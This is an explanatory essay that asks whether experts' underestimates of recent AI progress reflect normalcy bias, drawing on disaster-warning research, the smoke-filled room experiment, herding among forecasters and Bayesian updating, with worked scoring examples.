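# Normalcy bias and expert disbelief in rapid AI progress

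## What normalcy bias means and how expert forecasts are judged

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or minimise warnings of a disruption and to expect life to go on as usual. The term comes from the psychology of disasters, where it describes people who stay at home while a flood or hurricane approaches. Something similar may have happened with forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that for more than a decade researchers repeatedly underestimated how quickly breakthroughs would arrive. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results and finds that most were too slow, with the leaders of AI companies as the main exception. Experts surprised by the speed of AI may have shown normalcy bias, or they may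 have reasoned sensibly from what they knew and turned out wrong.

### From disaster warnings to forecasts

In a 1994 article about helping people through every stage of a disaster, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health centres, defined normalcy bias as underestimating either the probability or the extent of a disruption. They also described an "abnormalcy bias", which means underestimating how well victims can cope. Normalcy bias can affect people in charge as well as people at risk. The reference entry *Normalcy Bias* describes officials who show both biases when they keep quiet about a danger because they wrongly think it unlikely and also doubt that the public could make use of the news.

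Disbelieving a warning is different from making a forecast that proves too low. People who disbelieve a disaster warning have heard it, and the question is whether they gave it the weight it deserved. Even then, their doubt can have a reasonable basis, such as the earlier false alarms that residents recalled in *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*. A forecast can be too low when there was no warning, or when the forecaster weighed the warning fairly and found it weak. To attribute a low AI forecast to normalcy bias, one would have to show, beyond the low forecast itself, that good evidence of rapid change existed at the time, that the forecaster knew of it, and that the forecaster discounted it because it implied a break with ordinary life.

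Several related errors also produce low forecasts, even when there has been no warning to disbelieve. Status quo reasoning is predicting that things will stay as they are, which is distinct from status quo bias, the preference that they should. Exponential growth bias is underestimating how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. Scope insensitivity is giving nearly the same answer when the size, number or time span in a question changes greatly. Underreaction is revising a belief by less than the evidence warrants. "Normalization bias", a term that *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* takes from earthquake research, is the habit of reading one harmless event as a sign that the next will be harmless too. A regime shift is a change in the process that produces the data, not an error by the forecaster, and after one, past frequencies mislead even careful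 forecasters.

### Whose forecasts

The relevant groups are AI researchers, superforecasters, economists, company leaders and the general public. The researchers are domain experts, meaning they have professional knowledge of the subject but may have no record as forecasters. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and asked why their answers should be trusted. A long-term study had found that political experts' predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. But progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs, and the combined prediction of many people is usually more accurate than that of one person picked at random.

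Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions, but often have no special knowledge of AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND caution in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to distant, unprecedented events. Company leaders can see internal data that outsiders lack, but they also have money at stake. The firms that invest most heavily often make the most aggressive claims about timing, so their spending is weak independent evidence for their forecasts.

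Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists tend to forecast when the economy will change. They give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, forecasts that could both be right.

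A fair comparison therefore requires asking everyone the same question at the same time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this every month. Its early rounds included 68 economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweighted to represent the US population. Most of the public participants had been keen participants in earlier research, so they probably follow such questions more closely than most people do.

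### What the forecasts are about

Many forecasts of AI progress concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare AI systems. The score is typically the percentage of problems a system solves. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. Scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years of release, after which the benchmarks can no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. Test questions also leak into the text developers use to train their models, which inflates scores.

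The time horizon is meant to be a more intuitive measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates how the systems' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a system should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

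These estimates have become rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those are guesses. METR added harder tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

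A good test score may also reveal little about how well a model does ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office, and Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons projected from that index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios concern projections rather than METR's own measurements, so they are mainly evidence against extending the chart to real jobs. A forecaster can greatly underestimate progress on a benchmark and still be about right on the economy, so it makes sense to judge the two forecasts separately.

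### How to read and score a forecast

A forecast of whether an event will happen is a probability. For a quantity or a date, forecasters usually give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to be above or below, and often percentiles around it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40, which means a 60% chance that the result would fall between those two percentiles. A survey's group median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order.

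Median forecasts are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The typical expert therefore gives AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40% (half of 80%) rather than 50%, though this is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Median dates also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

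A forecast can start from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case at hand is called the inside view. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, describe a simple procedure for the outside view: choose a class of similar past projects, collect at least five results, and take the median as the 50% estimate for the new one. Choosing the class is difficult, and forecasters who all take the outside view can disagree because they chose different classes. A forecaster who looks at earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI, which ended in "winters" of slow progress, will expect disappointment. Another who looks at how quickly AI systems mastered recent benchmarks will expect them to master the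 next one within a couple of years.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should happen. Most people are poorly calibrated. Davies and Roy-Stang give the example of ranges that people are 98% confident in but that contain the true value 68% of the time. Such overconfident ranges are too narrow and miss on both sides, whereas a forecaster who expects too little change misses mostly on one side.

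The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster cannot improve their average score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose the real chance of the event is *p* and the forecast is *f*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is zero only when the forecast equals the real chance.

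### When misses amount to bias

The same formula shows why one miss proves little. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and a rival who says 25% has a worse one, about 0.11. But if the event happens, the rival scores better, 0.56 against 0.81. A single surprise also can't establish a cognitive bias under the definition that Davies and Roy-Stang adopt, which requires that "human cognition reliably produces representations that are systematically distorted", because one case can't show that a distortion is reliable.

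Several misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single miss. If a forecaster's medians are unbiased, each result is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the chance that ten independent results all come in faster than forecast is one in 1,024. The chance is much higher if the results are not independent. If the ten questions fall into three groups, and every question in a group depends on the same underlying trend, it is one in eight. If one trend drives all ten, it is one in two. Todd describes often setting forecasts halfway between a faster and a slower trend in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. The faster trend held, so one wrong guess caused several misses. Similarly, a thousand researchers missing the same question does not amount to a thousand tests, because they have read much the same papers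 and only one outcome occurred.

Comparisons between groups also suffer from a shortage of data. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much between questions that two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

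A tally taken before the deadlines pass also tends to hold more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. If a forecaster predicts that AI will reach a certain level in December and a system reaches it in April, the forecast is already known to be too slow, but a forecast that is too fast can't be shown wrong until December. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in March, ten months before it fell due. Some forecasts that have come due were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in their own scenario.

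Hindsight makes forecasts harder to judge fairly, because people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. To counter this, Davies and Roy-Stang recommend keeping a written record of each forecast and the reasons for it. Such records can also help distinguish between causes of low forecasts, which scores alone cannot do. Exponential growth bias should produce larger errors the further ahead a forecast reaches. Normalcy bias should appear most on questions where a high answer would mean upheaval, and least on dull technical ones. A mistaken assumption about a trend should stop causing errors once the forecaster drops it. Todd had dropped one by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts from then on.

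## Why people disbelieve warnings, and how others influence them

Disaster researchers usually know what warning people received and when, which gives them an advantage over anyone who studies AI forecasts. According to *Disaster Preparedness and Response* (Tierney, 1993), their field studies go back to the early 1950s, when the US government paid for research on natural disasters, hoping to learn how people would behave after a nuclear attack.

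### From hearing a warning to acting on it

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) describes six stages in people's response to a warning. They hear it, understand it, believe it, personalise it (conclude that it applies to them), decide what to do, and do it. The process can fail at any stage. Wind or a noisy air conditioner may drown out a siren. If people hear that a flood has a 50% probability, some will think it almost certain and others fairly unlikely. Some may believe that a flood is coming but expect it to miss their street. People go through the stages again with each new message, so their belief builds up or fades over time.

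Tierney describes a similar sequence with an extra stage before action, in which people check whether the warning is true and whether others are taking it seriously. Researchers call this "milling". According to Ripley's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), a 2001 study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek found that most people asked to evacuate consulted four or more sources before deciding.

Normalcy bias mainly affects whether people believe a warning. Drabek's 1986 review of the field, which Tierney quotes, found that threatened people use any vagueness in a warning to reinterpret the situation as harmless. Mileti and Peek note that a flood warning is also harder to believe on a sunny day or when the neighbours are staying put.

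Vague warnings can also make people overreact. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Auf der Heide observes in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (2004) that people are more likely to assume the worst when a threat is unfamiliar or invisible, such as radiation or a chemical leak. Advanced AI is also unfamiliar, so the disaster literature does not clearly predict that people will play down warnings about it.

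### How long people wait

Some of the best measurements come from the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed nearly 900 survivors. Ripley reports that they waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and that some waited up to half an hour. At least 70% spoke to other people before trying to leave, and about 1,000 people shut down their computers first. Elia Zedeño, who worked on the 73rd floor of Tower 1, felt the building lurch and shouted to ask what was happening. She wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. A colleague screamed at her to get out, and even then she walked in circles looking for things to take.

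Disbelief accounts for only some of this delay. Some people were helping colleagues, others had disabilities, and many in Tower 2 were following instructions to stay where they were, which might have been good advice in another skyscraper fire. It is also unclear how much people's sense of danger affected when they left. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) compares several studies of the attack. In one study of 1,444 occupants, those who thought the situation was serious had 3.8 times the odds of leaving with less delay. Another study, of 803 occupants, found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay, but it measured perceived risk with a single yes-or-no question about whether other people were in danger of being killed. Both studies relied on survivors' memories, which may have been affected by what they later learned about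 the attack.

After a landslide killed 75 people in Japan's Hiroshima Prefecture in 2014, the prefecture put great effort into disaster education. *Can nudges save lives?* (Ohtake, 2021) reports that the share of residents who had checked shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. Yet only 0.74% of people evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018.

Better knowledge was evidently not enough to make people leave, but this does not mean that 99% of them disbelieved the warnings. Anyone on safe ground had good reason to stay. Ohtake allows that some people may have understood the danger and rationally decided not to leave early. The drawbacks of evacuating, such as the journey and the lack of privacy in a shelter, are certain, while the benefit depends on a disaster that may not happen. Others may have planned to leave once the official advice came and then put it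 off.

### The claim that 80% of people show normalcy bias

There is only weak support for the claim, common in popular accounts, that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which is often cited for the claim, gives a figure of about 70% and does not tie it to a study. It lists Time, which published Ripley's article, among its sources. Ripley writes that 10% to 15% of people stay calm and act efficiently, another 15% or less become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. Subtracting the two smaller groups leaves 70% or more.

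Ripley's description of the majority as "stunned and bewildered" comes from the British psychologist John Leach. In *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004), he analysed witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official reports from shipwrecks and aircraft emergencies. These records are good evidence that people freeze, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how many do, because they are not a representative sample of people in disasters. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) credits Leach with a "10/80/10 rule", in which 80% of people are stunned.

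The percentages may come from the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who studied behaviour in several disasters for *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951). In *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, Jones, Harris and colleagues cite Tyhurst for the estimate that 12% to 25% of people behave effectively when disaster strikes, 60% to 75% are dazed, and 10% to 25% are highly agitated. The figures are similar, but that does not prove that later writers took theirs from Tyhurst.

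A bigger problem is that these figures are about shock during a disaster, whereas normalcy bias is about disbelief in a warning. The figures are doubtful even for shock. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, call the idea that survivors are stunned and helpless a myth, since survivors commonly organise the first rescues. A single percentage for all disasters would also mean little, because responses vary so much between them. Auf der Heide reports that 70% to 80% of the people on Galveston Island in Texas stayed there through Hurricane Carla in 1961, whereas at Three Mile Island far more people left than needed to.

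### The smoke-filled room

Real disasters involve too many other factors to show clearly how much people influence one another. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley isolated that influence in an experiment they described in a 1968 paper, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited male Columbia University students to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Smoke then began to puff through a small vent in the wall, and by the end of the session it was thick enough to obscure vision. The experimenters ended the session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

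| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The sample was small. The actors were probably more impassive than real strangers would be, so the groups of three real students are the more realistic test, and they too were much slower to respond than students alone.

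In interviews afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. So the presence of other people seems to have changed what the students believed as well as what they did.

Latané and Darley's explanation, now known as pluralistic ignorance, is that each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose three people each think there is a one in three chance that the smoke means fire. None of them wants to look foolish, so each tries to appear calm while glancing at the other two. Each sees two calm people, concludes that they have judged the smoke harmless, and becomes less worried. But the others' calm provides almost no information about the smoke, because they are also waiting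 and have not reached their own conclusions.

The same influence can encourage people to act. Ohtake describes a survey experiment in which Hiroshima residents read different messages about a hypothetical flood. One message said that most past evacuees had left because others around them were leaving, and that readers who left could save the lives of people close to them. It increased stated intention to evacuate compared with the prefecture's usual message, although people may not act on that intention in a real flood.

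### When waiting is reasonable

Drury and colleagues mention an argument that people have good reasons to underreact to fire alarms, because fires are unlikely and most alarms are false or tests. If a building has had 50 alarms and one fire, the next alarm has a 2% chance of being real, judging by the base rate. Auf der Heide cites a study of a nursing home where residents had been through several false alarms, and some ignored the warning of a real fire until they heard people screaming.

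Kinateder and colleagues describe deciding when to respond to signs of fire as a signal detection problem. A person who responds to weaker signs will catch more real fires but also respond to more false alarms, so people can't eliminate both missed fires and false alarms just by becoming more or less cautious. Mileti and Peek report that people may still respond well to warnings after a false alarm if someone explains why it was wrong, but that they eventually ignore sirens that keep malfunctioning without explanation.

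Deciding whether to act on a warning is also different from deciding whether to believe it. A simple rule is to act when:

probability × loss > cost of acting

Here, "loss" means the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose leaving home for a night costs a resident the equivalent of $300 in money and trouble, and would prevent $50,000 of harm if a flood came. The resident should leave if the probability of a flood is above 0.6% (300 ÷ 50,000). At 2%, leaving prevents an expected $1,000 of harm, so it is worth the $300 even though there is a 98% chance that the house will stay dry.

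A neighbour might think a flood much more likely, at 30%, but be caring for a bedridden parent for whom moving would be dangerous. If leaving would cost the equivalent of $20,000 and prevent the same $50,000 of harm, the expected benefit is only $15,000, so the neighbour should stay. Someone who takes the warning more seriously may therefore stay while someone who doubts it leaves, so a low evacuation rate, such as Hiroshima's, is weak evidence of disbelief. A forecast is better evidence of what someone believes because it states the probability they assign to the event.

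Checking can be reasonable under the same rule. If the first resident thought the chance of a flood was 0.4%, leaving would not be worthwhile, but calling a friend upstream would take almost no effort and might raise the estimate to 20%. But the longer people delay, the less harm they can prevent by leaving. After two airliners collided at Tenerife in 1977, people on the Pan Am plane had at least 60 seconds to get out before fire engulfed it, Ripley reports, and 326 of the 396 on board died. A minute spent checking could be fatal there but is unlikely to matter to someone with a day's notice of a hurricane.

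### The fire alarm essay and its reply

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the smoke-filled room experiment to AI in an essay called *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that the main function of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge. Everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of a fire, but it does not remove the embarrassment of leaving.

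Yudkowsky expects no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. Researchers have not agreed on any event that would show AGI to be close, and he thinks most will go on calling it distant until very near the end. One reason is that they judge how hard a problem is using their current tools, whereas the people who eventually solve it will have better ones. He argues that experts would disagree in much the same way whether AGI was near or far, so waiting for them to agree is a bad plan. He does not conclude from this that AGI must be near.

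He supports this with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

Both examples are broadly accurate. Wright told the story in a 1908 speech, recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, when the brothers' glider trials had gone badly. The Fermi story comes from the recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. As with the rule above, a 10% chance of a very large loss can justify a great deal of action. Fermi was soon running experiments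 to find out whether fission released the neutrons that a chain reaction would need.

Two stories are too few to show that experts usually expect breakthroughs too late. Yudkowsky also chose people who succeeded soon after expressing doubts, and left out researchers who expected quick success and waited decades. But his argument requires only that a breakthrough can be close when leading experts think it is not, and the two examples support that.

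Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 in *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*. "Groupstruck" is Grace's word for people who fail to act because they are in a group. Grace doubts that fear of looking frightened explains as much inaction as Yudkowsky suggests, and argues that real fire alarms also work by giving people evidence of a fire. Most large dangers have no such alarm, yet people start to act on some of them as evidence accumulates and they discuss it. On this view, searching for one decisive signal distracts from making it easier for people to voice concern.

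Later events give some support to each side. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No single agreed signal had prompted it, which fits Grace's account. But a public list of names does some of what Yudkowsky thinks an alarm does, because it lets people who are privately worried see that respected colleagues are worried too. The statement gave no date for AGI, so it shows that the signatories were willing to speak about a danger but is little evidence of whether their forecasts were right.

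### Reputation and herding among forecasters

Professional forecasters may also copy one another to protect their reputations. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how this could be rational. Suppose an employer can't tell good forecasters from bad ones. Good forecasters tend to agree because their evidence reflects the same truth, while bad ones respond to noise and so disagree at random. A forecaster who contradicts everyone else therefore looks like a bad one. It can be safer to ignore one's own evidence and repeat the common view, especially since everyone shares the blame if that view is wrong. Forecasters can also be penalized for dissent before the outcome is known, as the economist Raghuram Rajan was in 2005 when he warned about risks in the financial system.

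There is some evidence that career risk keeps forecasters close to the consensus. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making earnings forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Similarly, Owen Lamont found in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) that economic forecasters made more extreme forecasts as they became older and better established.

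Other evidence points against herding. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, found that analysts tended to exaggerate their disagreements with the consensus. If an analyst's forecast was above the consensus, the result was more likely than not to fall below the forecast. Herding would produce the reverse pattern, because analysts would stay too close to the consensus. Forecasters may stand out to get noticed, and AI companies may do so because bold claims are good for business. So herding is a possible cause of forecasts of slow AI progress, but it can't be assumed.

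Where herding does occur, it can make a group look slower to learn than its members are. Suppose the published consensus is that AGI will arrive in 2060, and new evidence convinces every forecaster in the group that 2040 is more likely. In each round of forecasts, they all publish a date halfway between their own view and the latest consensus. The consensus moves to 2050, then 2045, then about 2042. To an outsider this looks like underreaction, although every forecaster had fully changed their mind before the first round.

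### From burning buildings to professional judgement

Some explanations for why people delay in disasters do not apply to AI forecasts. Forecasters have months or years to think, so shock and freezing are irrelevant. Many of the practical reasons people have for not evacuating are also absent, because a researcher can forecast AGI by 2030 without changing anything about their own life.

Vagueness is more likely to matter, because people define AGI in different ways and can easily treat each new advance as something less important, much as residents reinterpret an unclear flood warning. This can be reasonable, since high benchmark scores have often overstated how useful a system is at ordinary work. The AI winters work like false alarms, but how much caution they justify now depends on whether the problems that caused them still exist.

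Checking with colleagues over a period of years is useful if they have tested the systems themselves or know of different evidence, but much less useful if they are relying on one another's opinions. In that case, a field can settle on a long timeline because everyone thinks everyone else has good grounds for it, and surveying more of its members would not correct the error.

Surveys can help separate pluralistic ignorance from fear for one's reputation. Researchers risk little damage to their reputations when their answers appear only as part of a group median. If the median forecasts still underestimate the pace of progress, reputation is unlikely to be the main cause, although pluralistic ignorance could still be, because it changes what people privately believe. A survey could test for pluralistic ignorance by asking researchers for their own forecast and their guess at their colleagues'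 median forecast. If most of them expected faster progress than they thought their colleagues did, they would be misreading one another as the students in the waiting room did. If their guesses were accurate, the slow forecasts would need another explanation.

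## Expecting no change and updating too slowly

Forecasters with no colleagues to copy and no reputation to protect can still expect too little change. They may assume that things will stay as they are, which often produces good forecasts, or they may notice evidence of change but revise their forecasts too little. Researchers have studied both habits.

### Preferring the status quo and predicting it

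Status quo bias is a preference, and the best-known evidence for it concerns choices rather than forecasts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the students had inherited money and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and would cost almost nothing to move. When the inheritance was cash, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when much of the money was already in municipal bonds, and 21% when much of it was in one of the other investments.

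Some of these groups were small (only 19 students read that the money was already in municipal bonds), but the same pattern appeared in most of the questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from all the answers that if two options were equally popular when neither was in place, making one the status quo would give it a lead of 59% to 41%.

The finding has mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found the bias in the questions about dividing a road safety budget, investing the inheritance and choosing a college job, but little sign of it in the one about the colour of a new car. This may be because changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing, whereas people may imagine that changing jobs means moving house and making new friends,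 even if the question does not mention it. If so, some of the apparent bias is a reasonable dislike of upheaval.

None of these questions asked people to predict what would happen. A researcher who wants AI to progress slowly can still forecast that it will progress quickly, so status quo bias can't explain a low forecast unless the forecaster's wishes also affect their predictions.

Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions suggests how the status quo could directly affect a forecast. Students played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, students gave it 153,000 on average. When the earlier figure was 300,000, they gave the town 200,000. They seem to have started from the existing number and adjusted it, which psychologists call anchoring. A forecaster who starts from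 today's value and adjusts upwards could likewise stop too soon, though the students were choosing an allocation rather than predicting one.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers: something, such as economic growth, would stay the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock compared the experts with several simple rules. One rule gave each answer a one in three chance. Others used the base rate of each answer, or assumed the most recent trend would continue. On average, the experts were about as accurate as the equal-chance rule and less accurate than the better extrapolation rules. Statistical models fitted to past data were more accurate still.

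These experts had far more information about their subjects than the rules used. Their knowledge let them think of reasons why this case would be different, but these were often too weak to justify departing from the base rate. Anyone who has learned this lesson will be slow to predict upheaval, and will usually be right.

A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right less often on questions that look further ahead. Suppose an upheaval has a 10% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within three months is under 3%, so the forecaster will be right on about 97% of three-month questions. Over ten years the chance is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the forecaster will be wrong on about two-thirds of ten-year questions.

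"No change" can mean two things. Suppose the top score on a benchmark was 40% two years ago, 50% last year and 60% this year. Next year's score will be 60% if the level does not change, or 70% if the trend does not change. The trend is the more sensible baseline for anything that has been rising steadily, but it still assumes that the rate of progress will stay the same. If progress speeds up and the score reaches 85%, both forecasts are too low. Someone can therefore expect a great deal of progress and still be using status quo reasoning, because they expect the pace to stay the same.

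### Bags of chips

Psychologists have measured underreaction since the 1960s with bags of coloured chips. An experimenter has two bags, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

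Most people say between 70% and 80%. The correct answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly blue bag. Each blue chip therefore cancels out one red chip, which leaves four extra reds:

odds of the mostly red bag = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1

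The correct probability is about 97%. A single red chip would justify an answer of 70%, so people who say 70% after 12 draws are treating four red chips' worth of evidence as if it were one. Even people who say 80% are giving the evidence less weight than two red chips would justify.

Ward Edwards's 1968 review of this research, *Conservatism in human information processing*, described people's changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' theorem requires, but too small. "Conservatism" here means underreaction, not a political position. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported three experiments in which conservatism did not shrink as people saw more chips but did shrink when each chip was less informative.

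People also tend to judge evidence by how lopsided it looks. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives the example of a coin that is biased 70% towards either heads or tails. Four heads in five flips feels like more convincing evidence of a bias towards heads than 32 heads in 60. But the longer series is stronger evidence, because it has four more heads than tails and the shorter one has only three more. People may therefore give too little weight to a long record of modest AI advances and too much to a short run of spectacular ones.

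The chip-drawing task may exaggerate how much people underreact in ordinary life, where evidence rarely comes as independent draws of known reliability. Five newspaper articles, for example, may all report the same laboratory result. People who have learned to discount such repetition may do the same in the task, even though each chip is separate evidence.

### Noticing that the trend has changed

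In the chip task the bag stays the same throughout, but technology forecasters must also consider that the underlying trend may change without their knowing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a regime shift has just put AI progress on a faster trend. Three surprisingly good results then arrive, each three times as likely if the shift has happened as if it has not. The odds of a shift start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and each result multiplies them by three.

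| Surprises so far | Odds of a shift | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 59% |

The forecaster is right to think the first surprise was probably a fluke, but after the third, a shift is more likely than not. Someone who dismisses each surprise as a fluke and returns to 5% before the next one won't ever put the chance of a shift above 14%, however many surprises arrive.

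Two careful forecasters can still disagree widely after seeing the same three surprises. One who started at 1% would end at 21%, while one who started at 20% would end at 87%. If all three surprises are test scores from one unusually good model, they may count as little more than one, and the right answer may be closer to 14% than to 59%.

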